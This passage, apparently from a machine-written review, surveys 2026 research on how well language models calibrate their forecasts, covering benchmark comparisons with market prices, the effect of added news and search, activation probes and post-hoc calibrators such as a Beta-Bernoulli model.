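In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the second objection. ForecastBench gives systems the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price they received. None, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system that copied a well-calibrated price would look well calibrated without judging anything itself.

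Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites to prevent this. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of their eight models scored close to the market price or slightly above it when they could search. Without search, all eight did worse than the market. The sample is small, and 19 of the contracts had slightly different rules from the question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another benchmark, reports that research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested, but that all 12 still did worse than the market.

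*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* compared models with the crowd on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and found a much larger gap. The crowd had a Brier score of 0.061 and an ECE of 0.055, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.146 and 0.104. But the crowd probably had better information, because the Polymarket figures include prices from each market's opening to its close, by which time the outcome may have been nearly certain.

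### Question type and added news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 150 questions created between January and July 2025, 25 in each of six categories. They then repeated the test, giving the models up to ten news excerpts for each question from before it opened. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with news |
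|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

News made both models' calibration worse on geopolitics and technology. It raised all four models' accuracy on finance and lowered three models' accuracy on entertainment.

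These figures are very noisy. With 25 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on how many bins its forecasts filled. The other two models seem to have had the same problem with the answer format as those in KalshiBench. GPT-4.1 got 88% of geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score couldn't have exceeded 0.34.

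In some cases, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after it was given news excerpts. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. When given headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence. In another case, a model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. It changed its answer to no after it was given news excerpts about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

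Wang and colleagues saw a similar error when models forecast whether India would launch an uncrewed test flight by mid-September, which it didn't. Every model put the chance at 40% or less when it had only the news archive. With only web search, four models put it between 50% and 75%, and two of those four cited a launch window from social media instead of newer official guidance.

Overall, though, search helped far more often than it hurt in this newer test. One difference from the earlier test is that the models chose what to search for and could read whole articles, instead of receiving a fixed set of excerpts. With search, the average model did best on health questions and did no better on culture and weather than if it had always answered 50%.

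No category seems reliably easy. In Li and colleagues' results, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best category (Brier score 0.102) but Opus 4.6's worst (0.229). This comparison used only 34 geopolitics questions, but the differences between categories were generally much larger than those between Claude models.

Researchers have tested models less on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that models did significantly worse on these questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier.

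### Is the error in the judgement or in the number?

A model's forecasts can be badly calibrated because it has poor information about an event, or because it turns good information into the wrong probability. The second problem is easier to fix, and two studies from 2026 suggest that it accounts for much of the calibration error, though not for most of the gap between models and a perfect forecaster.

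The table shows how much better calibrated Sarfati and colleagues' probes of internal activations were than the models' stated confidence.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

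For the Eternis model, the probe improved calibration by correcting the scale of the confidence values, but it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The model's stated confidence was nearly accurate below 50% but much too high above that. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

For the GLM models, the probes also ranked forecasts better. Some of that advantage came from replies that revealed an answer or probability partway through the reasoning. After the team removed those replies, the improvement was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

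The probes were less well calibrated on unfamiliar material. On questions based on Al Jazeera articles, the Eternis probe's ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

Long reasoning doesn't seem to be the main source of this confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger Eternis model to answer without reasoning first, its confidence barely changed and its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points lower. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions.

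A probe needs access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial model don't have. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduces the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which needs only the question and the model's forecast. A separate one-billion-parameter model takes both as input and outputs a corrected probability.

The calibrator represents its uncertainty with Beta distributions, which spread belief over the possible values of a probability. A Beta distribution has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and its mean is the corrected forecast:

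corrected probability = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

A Beta distribution with *α* = 30 and *β* = 20 has a mean of 60%. One with *α* = 3 and *β* = 2 has the same mean but is wider, which represents more doubt about the 60%. A single outcome can't distinguish between these two cases, so the calibrator also learns from how widely human forecasts varied. In practice it combines five Beta distributions, in case opinion is split.

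The team trained it on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 include two older corrections: Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated to corrected probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
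| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling, which rescales forecasts without changing how they rank events, achieved about four fifths of the gain in Brier score. The remaining Brier score of 0.125 shows the limit of such corrections, which can make forecasts better calibrated but add little information about the events.

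The older methods did not transfer well. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while the new calibrator lowered it to 0.059. A simple curve learned on one set of questions may mostly reflect how often events in that set happen.

Correcting a model's forecasts can also reduce calibration error as much as further training does. Qwen3-8B's stated forecasts had an ECE of 0.164. Training the model on news events, which produced OpenForecaster-8B, reduced this to 0.084, while applying the calibrator to the original Qwen3-8B reduced it to 0.050. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that, in a different test, training a model to search and forecast cut its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128.

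### Why these scores don't identify the cause

Nel suggests that models are overconfident because training rewards correct predictions without penalising misplaced confidence, and because people prefer confident replies. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing five models from five companies can't test them. The models differ in training data, size, cutoff date and later training, and any of these differences could explain why one is better calibrated than another.

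The claim that reasoning harms calibration has the same problem. KalshiBench included GPT-5.2 only at its highest reasoning setting, so it had no lower setting for comparison. *ConfidenceBench* compared GPT-5 at different reasoning settings, and the model's Brier score was better at the standard and high settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at the low one (0.141).

Calibration scores also depend on factors other than training. In Wang and colleagues' test, access to search changed every model's score. The test also ran the GPT models in OpenAI's coding tool, Claude in Anthropic's, and the others in the researchers' own software, which makes the models harder to compare. Comparing results across papers is even harder. Xu et al. decline to combine published scores into a single ranking, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that some left out details of the software the models ran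 in.

For the same reasons, GPT-6 Astra's low ECE isn't evidence that accuracy-only rewards are harmless. Its developer may have rewarded calibration as well, or search may have made up for a weakness caused by training. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need to compare copies of one model that differ only in how they were rewarded, as Chandak and colleagues did.
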